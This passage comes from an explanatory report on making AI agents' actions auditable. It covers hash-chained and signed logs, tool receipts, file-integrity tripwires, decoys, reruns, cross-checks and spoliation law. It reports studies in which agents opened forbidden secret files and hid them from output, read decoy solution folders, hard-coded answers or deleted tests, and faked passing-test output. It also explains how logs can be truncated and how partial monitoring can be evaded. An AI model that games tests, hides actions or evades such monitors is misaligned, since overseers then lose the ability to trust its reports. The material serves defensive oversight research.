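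The logger attaches a tag to each entry, computed from the entry and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. If the logger used the same key throughout, an intruder who found it could forge the whole log. So the logger derives a new key after every entry and erases the old one:

$$K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

Suppose an agent takes over the machine just after entry 500. It finds $K_{501}$ and can use it to forge entry 501 and every later entry. To alter entry 400, it would need $K_{400}$, but the logger has erased that key, and recovering it from $K_{501}$ would require reversing the hash function. An auditor who kept $K_1$ on a different machine can compute all 500 keys and check every tag.

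Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formalised this property in 1997. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey described a method that needs little computation and also encrypts the entries. An intruder cannot read entries written before the break-in, and cannot change or destroy them without detection. The method does not guarantee the integrity or secrecy of entries written after the break-in.

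Anyone who has the auditor's copy of $K_1$ can derive every later key and forge the entire log. If the operator keeps that copy, the tags are good evidence against an agent that broke in, but poor evidence for the operator in a lawsuit, because the operator could have forged them.

Separate tags also don't stop an intruder from cutting off the end of the log. If the intruder deletes entries 451 to 500 and their tags, the first 450 still pass every check. Nitro, the system that Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built for Linux, keeps one running tag that covers all entries so far. It occasionally stores an encrypted copy of this tag for auditors. If the copy weren't encrypted, an intruder could delete recent entries and put back an old tag that matched the rest. Nitro also computes the tag and replaces the key for each event before the event enters any queue. Its security depends on nobody being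 able to recover an erased key and on the intruder being unable to read the machine's secrets before taking control.

A logger's speed also affects how complete its log is. In stress tests, QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost between 31% and 98% of its data because it couldn't keep up, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%.

### Signed records of an agent's tool calls

An AI model can't run a command by itself. It produces a request, and another program, the tool executor, carries it out. The executor is therefore a natural place for the logger, provided that the executor runs where the agent can't modify it. It can record the request, run the command, add the output, sign the entry and only then pass the output back to the model. Recording the request first ensures that a command that crashes the logger still leaves an entry.

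*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks (the software that runs a model as an agent) and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a second model from another company gave the same classification for 15 of the 16. No person checked this particular property.

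Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent or who should write them. Yue Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

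Several research systems put the signing key out of the model's reach. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the program that executes the agent's tool calls creates a signed receipt for each one. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output, the time, and facts such as the number of results. If the agent tells a user that it found five emails but the receipt lists three, the software flags the claim. In tests on 1,800 simulated responses, two-thirds of them with planted errors, the software detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that had never happened. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) issues receipts from a separate process, and its software also provides no function for signing text that the model wrote.

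The receiver of a signed log entry also needs to know whether it reflects what the executor did or only what the agent reported. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a protocol for messages between agents that makes this distinction. When one agent tells another that some tests passed, it attaches entries from a log it can't write to. The receiver treats the claim as proven only if an executor or other independent party recorded the result. If the agent only reported the result, the claim stays "unproven", even if the signature is valid.

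Ghosh tested PCM on 712 false messages of 16 kinds. The protocol rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted ten. Each of those ten cited an authentic log entry showing that tests had passed, but the entry no longer supported the claim because someone had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. PCM's designer also built the benchmark, so the benchmark's mix of false messages may suit the protocol better than an attacker's would.

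A log of commands and outputs may not show everything an agent did. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) built training environments whose logs also record attempts to reach the network and to open forbidden files. In one task, agents had to replace a leaked key without opening a file that held other services' secrets. Agents running Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 opened it in 11 of 24 runs, usually by searching the whole project for leftover copies of the leaked key. The search commands didn't name the file, and some agents filtered it out of the output, so someone reading only the commands and outputs could have missed the breach. The operating system reported each opening, and a signer outside the agent's reach recorded it.

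All these systems assume that the agent, or an intruder controlling it, can't access the signer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) assumes a stronger opponent, who may control both the agent and the operator's computers. In its design, called Sello, the outside service that the agent calls signs the receipt. If an agent books a flight, the airline's system signs a record of what it received and what it did, encrypts that record so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log.

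Sello also covers stolen keys. A thief who has a service's key could backdate a false receipt. Sello therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the public log accepted the entry, rather than on the date in the receipt.

The obstacle is that services have little reason to issue such receipts, and according to Figuera, none do. A service could also collude with the operator, so the design works only if at least one service the agent calls is honest.

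The measured costs are small, though the tests timed different things and mostly left out network delays.

| System | Who makes the trusted record | What outsiders must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu's tool receipts | The agent's runtime | The runtime and its operator | Under 15 ms to check a response |
| Ghosh's PCM | A signer and an executor outside the agent's control | The signer and the executor | About 1 ms to verify a message |
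| Ghosh's training environments | A signer in a separate container | The signer and the programs that report to it | Three extra containers per run; time not measured |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | A recorder between the agent and its tools | The recorder, until someone compromises it | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging |
| Figuera's Sello | The outside service | At least one honest service | 0.45 ms and 467 bytes per receipt |

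Tool calls often take seconds, so even the slowest of these systems would barely delay an agent. The harder part is running a separate signer and keeping its key safe.

### A false entry with a valid signature

A signed or chained entry can be false even if no one has altered it since it was written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a programming agent, by adding a hash chain to its record and then making the software write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

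Moving the signer away from the agent prevents that failure but not every false entry, because an executor signs the output it receives. While testing the training environments, Ghosh found that code in the agent's working folder could print a convincing but false summary of a passing test run, and the signer would have recorded that output accurately. The verifier now reruns the test conditions itself in a sealed environment. The spoofed tool calls of July 2026 raise the same problem, since a signer that received the false output would have signed it.

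An executor under an intruder's control will sign whatever the intruder wants. Remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program is running, can reduce this risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest later adding it to their recorder so that an outsider could check that the operator was running the published version. But the published version might still have a flaw, and someone might steal the hardware's key.

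### Actions that leave no entry

Yue Zhao gives a short proof that signatures can't show a log is complete. Suppose an operator claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the company. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In another, it also sent a third without approval and never logged it. The log is identical in both histories, including every hash and signature. Any method that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't establish that the claim is true.

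The same log can still help disprove the claim. If it contains an email that is missing from a complete list of approvals, the claim is false. A signed log written by the audited party can therefore be strong evidence against that party but weak evidence in its favour. To support the claim, the operator needs someone else to keep a record that would include every email, such as the log of a mail server that all outgoing messages must pass through.

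Entries can go missing without any intent to hide them. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. When a model requested several calls at once, for example, the software rejected the request, asked for a single call, and saved neither the request nor the rejection. The record still looked complete, and the researchers noticed the omissions only because they had kept a second record outside the agent software.

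Sello has a similar blind spot. An agent that works entirely inside its own environment calls no outside service and so produces no receipts. Even when receipts exist, the public log might withhold some of them, and the owner would find nothing wrong with the ones it returned.

### Logs that stop early

A log that ends at 14:05 may mean that the agent finished at 14:05, that the machine crashed, or that someone removed the rest. Outside deposits limit how much a tamperer can remove undetected, since a log that ends before the last deposit is obviously short. Entries made after that deposit could still have disappeared unnoticed.

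A closing entry helps, because an auditor can then treat a log without one as unfinished. Ghosh's training environments close the record at the end of each run, and the verifier gives no reward if the record is missing or fails its check. For agents that run indefinitely, the logger can instead send a signal at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. An auditor can infer from a missed signal roughly when recording stopped, but not why. Figuera suggests something similar for Sello but doesn't specify it. Someone has to watch for the signals, or the gap may go unnoticed until after the evidence is gone.

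### Storage, privacy and secrets

The protective data takes up little space. Entries in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder average 512 bytes, so 100,000 of them fill about 51 megabytes. Full inputs and outputs can be far larger. Storing only their hashes saves space, but a hash can only confirm a copy that someone still has. If the operator loses the only copy of an output, the log still shows that the output existed, but nobody can find out what it was.

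Permanent logs also conflict with privacy. An agent that handles email will log other people's messages, which someone may have a legal right to have erased, but deleting an entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and computing the chain from their hashes and from the decisions made about each call. After a set period, it removes the encrypted contents and adds an entry recording the removal. The chain still passes its check and the log still shows what the system decided, but nobody can read the messages.

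Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own encryption key, which lets an operator show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. But the software derives those keys from one key for the whole batch, so a court that ordered the operator to hand over the batch key could read everything in the batch. Erasing a single event's key also accomplishes nothing while the batch key survives, because the software could derive the erased key again. Whether destroying keys satisfies European data-protection law is unsettled.

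Logs can also leak passwords and keys, because commands and outputs often contain them. Ghosh's training environments replace secret values in the stored record with their names or hashes. Hashing is safe for long random keys but not for short secrets. Anyone who sees the hash of a four-digit PIN can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. PCM avoids this problem by mixing a long random value into the calculation and revealing that value only to people allowed to check the entry.

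## How do tripwires and independent cross-checks expose tampering?

A protected log covers only the events that reach it, and much of what an agent can alter, such as tests, settings and reports, sits in ordinary files. Operators can guard those files with tripwires, which are checks that raise an alarm when someone changes or uses something that should stay untouched. They can also compare the agent's account with records that other people or systems kept for their own reasons.

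### File-integrity monitoring

Kim and Spafford's *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire* describes an administrator who finds that someone logged in to her company's machines at 3 a.m. and deleted the accounting and audit files. Without those logs, she needs another way to find out what the intruder changed.

Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released a program called Tripwire in 1992 to detect tampering with files. As described in their paper *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (1993), the program stores a hash of each file on a list, along with details such as its owner and size. Later it computes the hashes again and reports every file that has changed, appeared or disappeared. The hash is needed because a file's contents can change while its size and date stay the same.

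An intruder who can edit the stored baseline hashes can hide changes to the files. Kim and Spafford recommend creating the baseline on an isolated machine, before anyone could have altered the files, and keeping it on read-only media or a server with restricted logins. The administrator also has to run a protected copy of Tripwire, because an altered copy could give false results.

Many files change all the time, so administrators choose which changes Tripwire reports. For a log, they can have it ignore growth but report shrinkage, which may mean that someone removed entries or only that the system started a new log on schedule.

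Thousands of sites were using Tripwire by early 1994, according to Kim and Spafford's *Experiences with Tripwire* (1994). Users told them that it had exposed several intruders. It had also detected file changes that colleagues had made without telling anyone, and at least one failing disk.

### Watching a test suite

Suppose an operator tells an agent not to change a folder of 40 test files. Before the run, a server that the agent can't reach stores a hash and a copy of each file. After the run, 38 hashes match, one differs, one file is missing and the folder contains a new file. The saved copies show what changed in the altered test. The comparison doesn't show who made the change, or what happened between the two measurements.

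Making the tests read-only, as in one of the ImpossibleBench experiments, would have prevented the edit. Hashing is still useful for the scorer and for files that must stay writable. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares the hash of its grading program with that of the published release. For each attempt, it also records possible signs of tampering, such as altered system packages or a starting commit dated after the agent's environment opened. An agent may have installed packages for ordinary reasons, but the late commit date is harder to explain.

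An alarm can detect file edits accurately and still be a poor guide to cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and monitored the test files for edits and deletions. On the 145 problems whose tests matched the instructions, Codex and Claude Code set off no alarms, although they wrote expected answers into their code in a total of four runs. Gemini CLI deleted the test script in about 3% of its runs and edited it in one run.

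Gemini's code was correct every time. It deleted the script only after the tests had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up. The researchers counted the edit as cheating because it removed a time limit, but the finished code also passed the original tests. In this small sample, every alarm the check raised was for correct code, and it missed the hard-coded answers. The models date from 2025, but the check would miss hard-coded answers from newer models too.

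### Decoys

A decoy is an item that no legitimate task has reason to touch. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with distinguishing four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes another variant, decoy passwords stored beside the real ones, so that a thief who cracks the file and tries a decoy reveals the theft. If each account had one real password and nine decoys, a thief who picked one at random would reveal the theft nine times in ten.

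*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) recounts how Stoll and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California watched an intruder for most of a year and used decoy files to help trace him. They invented memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme, made them readable only by their owner and the system manager, and attached an alarm. The intruder, who had obtained a system manager's privileges, spent more than an hour reading the files, which gave technicians time to trace his telephone connection.

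A few months later, a letter arrived from the United States addressed to a secretary who existed only in the decoy files. It showed that the files' contents had reached someone other than the person who had set off the alarm by opening them.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced automatically monitored decoys for AI agents in text-based games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) then added them to 89 programming and command-line tasks. Each task had an extra folder called "admin" that held the reference solution and the tests, and a program recorded every time the agent read or wrote to those files.

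| Agent's model | No warning | Vague warning about shortcuts | "Don't read the content of admin/" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent touched the decoy. An explicit ban stopped three of the agents completely, while the vague warning made Gemini more likely to look.

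### What does a triggered decoy prove?

Each alarm in this experiment proves that the agent accessed the files, but without a ban, access isn't clearly misconduct. A note in the folder explained that the folder held reference solutions and tests but didn't tell agents to stay out. Under the vague warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, when an agent would normally be looking around. Ghosh's agents likewise opened a forbidden file while searching a whole project for something else.

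In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the file containing the solution, and offered to redo the work without it. Someone who counted only alarms would have treated this run the same as one where the agent copied the solution and didn't disclose it.

Some decoys give more specific evidence. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in places that an honest agent has no reason to see. If one of these values turns up in the agent's answer, the hidden contents must have reached the agent somehow, because a chance match is practically impossible. Logging in with a decoy password requires an action beyond reading it, but an agent with no instructions about a password it finds may believe it's allowed to use it. The case for misconduct is much stronger if the operator had forbidden such use in writing.

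Backup programs and virus scanners also open files, which can cause false alarms. An operator can find these by leaving the decoy in place for a few days with no agent running. *Optional Traps* points out that few studies of decoys against AI agents include a comparison system with the same protections but no decoys, so it isn't clear how much decoys add.

A decoy that nobody touches is weak evidence of good conduct, because an agent that ignores one kind of opportunity to cheat may take another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of cheating. The models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 touched the decoy most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

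### The chance of an alarm

If an operator watches a share $f$ of the files and someone alters $k$ files at random, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 10% of the files are watched and ten files are altered, each alteration has a 90% chance of missing the watched files. The probability that all ten miss is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the chance of an alarm is about 65%. Watching 26% of the files would raise the chance of an alarm to 95%. But with 10% watched, someone who alters only one file, such as a failing test, has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm.

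The formula assumes that whoever alters the files can't tell which ones are watched. If they can recognise a share $q$ of the watched files and leave those alone, the watched share of the files they might alter falls from $f$ to $f(1-q)/(1-fq)$.

| Share of watched files recognised | Watched share of the remaining files | Chance of an alarm after ten alterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 65% |
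| Half | 5.3% | 42% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Partial watching therefore depends heavily on secrecy. An operator who hashes every protected file avoids this problem, because a tamperer has no unwatched files to choose from. Hashing a test suite takes moments, so there is little reason to watch only a sample. The arithmetic matters more for decoys and for checks that take a person's time.

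### Clean reruns

Some checks can be made after the run, even if no alarm went off during it. The operator can move the agent's code to a clean machine, run the original tests there and compare the result with the recorded one. *Sandman* (2026), a system for training agents, by default grades in a fresh environment and restores the official tests first. It also checks that the network access, memory limit, time zone and other conditions match the declared settings.

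Retesting on a clean machine isn't enough to expose tampering if the altered files are copied over with the code. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* describes a retest in a fresh environment without network access, but on the project exactly as the agent had left it. Any component the agent had fabricated would still be there, and the tests would pass again. The researchers chose this setup deliberately, for tasks that, like ImpossibleBench's, an agent could pass only by cheating. On an ordinary task, the fabrication could have gone undetected in the same retest.

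The code under test must also have no access to the answers or the evidence, so Ghosh's checks do not run if it could read the hidden tests or the logs. The verifier runs twice on each record and must reach the same verdict both times.

A rerun can disagree with the record for many innocent reasons. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 results from the archive of a self-modifying coding agent, six times each. In 23 cases (1.19%), all six runs contradicted the recorded verdict. Nine of these involved tests that needed a web page the sealed machine couldn't reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The remaining seven, all on one task, had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine.

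If tampering is rare, innocent mismatches at this rate would far outnumber those caused by tampering, as with automated timestamp checks. The true rate of innocent mismatches could vary a lot between projects, since all 23 of Ding and colleagues' cases came from just four tasks.

Sealing the machine can also make sound work fail. In tasks that Ding and colleagues chose as likely to cause trouble, six of 15 accepted solutions failed when the offline machine had only the software versions that the reference solution used. All six passed with the versions they needed.

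### Matching claims against outside records

Stoll's investigation began because the laboratory's accounts didn't balance. The intruder had created a user account without a billing address, and *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* in the Los Angeles Times put the discrepancy at 75 cents. The intruder disabled accounting and audit records wherever he could, so the computers he attacked held an incomplete history. But he had reached some of them through a defence contractor's modems, and the contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls. Stoll compared the contractor's telephone records with logs at other sites, found more targets, and learned that the attacks had started many months before the laboratory noticed.

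Investigators can do the same with an agent's report. In the invented example below, an agent describes a day's work on a rented computer.

| Agent's report | Outside record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded a dataset at 10:05 | Network log shows a large download at 10:05 | The records agree |
| Trained a model for six hours | Provider billed for 11 minutes | The claim is probably false |
| Checked the results by hand | No outside system would have recorded this | The claim is untested |
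| Nothing at 13:40 | Network log shows an upload at 13:40 | The action needs an explanation |

A match with an outside record supports only the part of the claim that the outside system could observe. A bill for six hours would show that the computer was on for six hours, not that it was training a model. Version-control records kept on another company's server can show when that server received a change, but not whether anyone tested it. Differences in time zones and billing periods can produce false mismatches.

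*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an automated check on the steps that an AI agent reports. Software outside the agent's control records its tool requests, commands and file activity, and a separate program compares this record with the agent's report. Unmatched entries may indicate hidden or invented actions. The program scores each session from 0 to 1 for how closely the two match.

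Such a score needs careful reading because ordinary summaries leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving an action out of a report is therefore normal, while a reported action that is missing from a complete log is much more suspicious. Denials depend even more on the log being complete, because a claim such as "I did not change the settings" is supported only by the absence of an entry.

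Language models can do the matching at scale, but they may accept too many unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of their model's verdicts by hand and judged 63 of the claims unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of those 63, so the researchers drew no conclusions about how often the agents made false claims.

Smyth and colleagues added a cross-check that doesn't rely on a log. They planted one to four defects in each collection of files that agents had to review. They first confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. A missed defect gives the investigator a reason to check the log, but it doesn't prove that the agent skipped a file, since a careful reader can overlook things.

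### Heartbeats and numbered entries

Heartbeats are regular signals that show a logger is still running. If the logger also numbers its entries and includes the latest number in each heartbeat, an investigator can often tell what kind of gap has occurred.

Suppose a logger sends a heartbeat to another machine every minute with the number of its latest log entry. The 14:05 heartbeat gives 412, and the next to arrive, at 14:09, gives 431. If the log contains entries 413 to 431, the logger kept working and the connection probably failed. If entries 413 to 420 are missing, they once existed and someone or something has removed them. But if the 14:09 heartbeat still gives 412, the logger probably stopped for a while, or nothing happened that it would have recorded. The investigator would need another source to find out what the agent did in those minutes.

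Lost messages cause false alarms. A heartbeat every minute makes 1,440 a day. If the network randomly loses one in a thousand, the operator will get about 1.4 false alarms a day. Waiting for two missed heartbeats in a row would cut this to about one every two years, but delay each alarm by a minute. In practice, network failures last longer than one message, so false alarms would be more common than this estimate.

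The logger must send the heartbeats and assign the numbers itself. If the agent did either, the result would be another self-written record.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Investigators often have time to check only a sample. Wijk and colleagues did this when they traced 100 random messages back to transcripts. If a share $p$ of all records is false, the chance that $n$ random checks find no mismatch is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the sample can't rule out at 95% confidence. For 100 checks,

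$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 2.95\%.$$

If a random check of $n$ records finds nothing wrong, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of false records at about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in samples of more than 30 patients. An operator with 10,000 records who checks 100 at random and finds nothing wrong could still have about 300 false ones.

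In the decoy experiment, Claude Opus 5 touched the forbidden folder in none of the 87 runs under the explicit ban, but it could still do so in up to about 3.4% of similar runs.

The rule assumes that the checks are independent. Ding and colleagues tested whether cutting a grader's network access made it reject solutions it had previously accepted. The grader rejected none of the 59 solutions, so the rejection rate could still be as high as 4.95%. They calculated that lowering this limit to 3% would take 99 solutions without a rejection. But the 59 solutions came from only 25 tasks, and the limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.3%.

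It also assumes that the check detects every false record. If it detects only a share $s$ of them, the limit rises to about $3/(ns)$. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested rejected 26 of 63 unsupported claims, or 41%. At that rate, up to about 7% of the records could still be false after 100 checks without an alarm. Their hand-checked sample wasn't representative of all claims, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why an operator should test a checker on known false records before trusting a clean result.

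### Two logs from one source

Two checks that each miss 10% of tampering will together miss only 1% if they fail independently, but they will still miss 10% if they always fail in the same cases.

Two logs that receive the same data don't independently confirm that the data is true. When OpenAI's agents produced false outputs in July 2026, any number of logs could have copied those outputs and agreed with each other. The three sources in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* observe different things, which makes them a better check, but if they run on one machine, a fault in its clock could give all three the wrong time.

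Repeating a measurement can create the same false confidence. In each of the seven unexplained cases, six reruns by Ding and colleagues agreed with one another, but a second machine gave a different answer. The six runs were therefore weak evidence of what should happen on other machines, though they were good evidence of what happened on the first.

AI judges can also make the same mistake as one another. In Gabor and colleagues' study, many of the judges missed cheating on a problem that had an incorrect test. The judges saw the problem and the agent's code but not the tests, so code written to pass the incorrect test could look like an honest mistake. Another judge with the same information would probably have missed the cheating too, but showing one judge the tests might have exposed it.

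Stoll's sources were more independent. He printed the intruder's keystrokes from the incoming lines, using equipment that even someone with full control of the computer could not detect. The telephone records came from another organisation's billing system. To hide a call from both, the intruder would have had to alter the printouts in the laboratory and the telephone company's records.

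## When does a missing or altered record count against the party that held it?

In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case heard in 1722, a chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stone while pretending to weigh it, and the boy got back an empty socket. He sued. The goldsmith would not produce the stone, so several jewellers testified about the value of the finest stone that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed it to be of lower quality, they should "presume the strongest case against him". The jury awarded the boy the value of the best jewels.

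The jury drew what lawyers now call an adverse inference, the conclusion that missing or altered evidence would have counted against the party that held it. One reason for drawing this inference is factual. Suppose the stone was worth either £10 or £100. A goldsmith who held the £10 stone could have saved money by producing it, so his refusal suggests he held the £100 stone.

The other reason is to deter such conduct and repair the harm it does. If both values were equally likely and the jury awarded the average, £55, a goldsmith with the £100 stone would gain £45 by keeping it. An award of £100 removes that gain. It also makes the goldsmith bear the cost of the uncertainty, which he caused and could end at any time by producing the stone.

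Both reasons lead to the same result for a thief, but they can conflict when someone loses evidence through carelessness. We may learn nothing from the loss about what the evidence contained, yet it can still leave an innocent opponent unable to prove a case. Much of the modern law of spoliation is about how to treat the careless party.

### Federal Rule 37(e), step by step

When a party to a civil case in a US federal court loses electronic information, the judge applies Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the current version, in effect since December 2015, and the drafting committee's notes.

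The judge first has to find that the party had a duty to keep the information because it was involved in a lawsuit or should have expected one. Rule 37(e) relies on the duty that courts had already developed, which the *Judicature* article *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes as owed to the courts and not to the other party. If the information disappeared before that duty began, the rule doesn't apply. A firm that broke a regulator's retention rule, or its own, did not necessarily have a duty to keep the same records for the lawsuit.

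Next, the party must have lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. The committee accepted that perfect preservation is often impossible, and listed events that may be outside a party's control, such as a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service or a malware attack. A judge may still ask whether the party knew of such a risk and protected against it. The judge can also consider the party's resources and experience, and expect more of a large company than of an individual who has never been to court.

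The judge then considers whether the information survives somewhere else. An email missing from the sender's mailbox may still be in the recipient's. If the parties can restore or replace the information through further discovery, the process of obtaining evidence from each other, the judge takes no further measures.

If the information is gone for good, the judge's options depend on harm and intent. If the loss has harmed the other party's case, which lawyers call prejudice, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. For example, the judge might exclude evidence that the lost material could have contradicted, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss.

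Harsher measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment. The judge need not separately find prejudice, because someone who destroys evidence to keep it from an opponent probably thought it would help the opponent. The judge can still choose a milder measure, and the committee warned against severe ones when the lost information was relatively unimportant.

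Suppose a customer threatens to sue a software firm on 1 March, and on 10 March the firm's server deletes the relevant log, as it does with all logs after 90 days. The firm's duty to preserve the log began on 1 March at the latest, and it could probably have paused the deletion. If a backup exists, the firm hands it over and the deletion doesn't count against it. If not, the judge can let the jury hear about the loss. To presume that the log was unfavourable to the firm, the judge would need evidence that someone there let the deletion go ahead to keep the log from the customer.

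### Negligence and intent

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through carelessness could justify an adverse inference. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), another article in Judicature, the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits had all concluded that negligence could be enough, as had the D.C. Circuit in at least one situation. The Second Circuit did so in *Residential Funding* (2002), reasoning that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone*). This argument about who should bear the loss doesn't depend on what the lost evidence contained.

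The committee rejected *Residential Funding* by name because a party's negligence, or even gross negligence, in losing information doesn't support the conclusion that the information was unfavourable to that party. The information may have favoured either side, so an adverse inference could change the outcome of a trial in a way that the information itself never would have.

Even after the amendment, some decisions in the Second Circuit referred to the old standard. The Second Circuit settled the question in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for using excessive force when they arrested him. One officer testified that he had used a taser on Hoffer twice and that each use produced a video, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log recorded only one use during the arrest. Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she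 saw an officer at the police station holding a USB drive and heard the officer say it showed "everything that we did and nothing that he did".

The trial judge refused to tell the jury that it could draw an adverse inference. The judge wasn't convinced that the first video had ever existed. The officers had also testified that the taser was used twice, which would be surprising if they had destroyed a video to hide one of those uses.

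The Second Circuit upheld that decision. It ruled that the severe measures require an intent to deprive the other party of the information, and that negligent or knowing conduct alone is not enough. For example, someone can knowingly delete a file to free up space without meaning to keep it from anybody.

The court also held that a party can prove this intent by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. Some trial judges had demanded "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard. The court chose the lower standard because it is the usual one in civil cases and nothing in the rule suggests another. It reasoned that even dismissing a lawsuit is less serious than deporting someone or ending their parental rights, for which courts may require stronger proof. It added that intent is already hard to prove, and that too strict a standard would weaken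 the deterrent.

*Hoffer* left *Residential Funding* in place for evidence that isn't electronic. In the Second Circuit, the negligent loss of a paper notebook can therefore support an adverse inference, but the negligent loss of the same notes in a computer file can't. The committee's reasoning about carelessness would apply equally to both, and the difference exists only because Rule 37(e) covers only electronic information.

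### Other courts, other thresholds

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about the control of US companies, has its own Rule 37(e). Its wording is close to the federal rule's, but it lets a judge draw an adverse inference if the party acted "recklessly or with the intent" to deprive its opponent of the information. *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (Laster, 2026), a decision of that court, describes recklessness as conscious awareness that an action or a failure to act may cause the loss of evidence. A person who ignores a written instruction to switch off automatic deletion may be reckless without wanting to hide anything.

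Delaware also makes prejudice easier to establish. The federal rule lets the judge decide which side must prove it. In Delaware, the party complaining of the loss need only give a plausible explanation of why the material could have been relevant, and the other side must then show that the loss did no harm.

New York's state courts can impose an adverse inference when a party loses evidence through gross negligence. *Court Imposes Spoliation Sanctions Against Cybersecurity Provider That Failed to Preserve Evidence* (Butt, 2026) describes a case in which an insurer had hired SKOUT to monitor its computer systems for signs of attack. After a ransomware attack, the insurer sued SKOUT for failing to detect and report suspicious activity. SKOUT had not preserved its internal chat messages, support tickets or historical alarm data. The judge found this grossly negligent, imposed an adverse inference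 and awarded legal fees, but declined to strike out SKOUT's defence. In a federal court, gross negligence would not have been enough for the adverse inference.

| Court and type of evidence | Conduct that can be enough for an adverse inference |
|---|---|
| US federal courts, electronic information | Intent to deprive the other party of it |
| Federal courts in the Second Circuit, other evidence | Negligence |
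| Delaware Court of Chancery, electronic information | Recklessness |
| New York state court, in the SKOUT case | Gross negligence |

### Timing, selection and lies

People rarely write down that they are destroying evidence to keep it from an opponent, so judges usually infer intent from circumstances. The wrestling case shows how judges do this, although Laster went no further than finding recklessness "at a minimum" and noted that he was describing the pretrial record.

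Stockholders of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) alleged that Vince McMahon, who controlled the company, steered its 2023 sale to Endeavor, a company run by a longtime friend. In return, they alleged, he received a senior position and help with a federal investigation into alleged sexual misconduct. McMahon and several executives had used Signal, a messaging app that keeps messages by default but lets users set any chat to delete them after a fixed time. In June 2022 they had received a legal hold, a notice instructing them to preserve documents. It made them responsible for making sure automatic deletion didn't destroy relevant messages.

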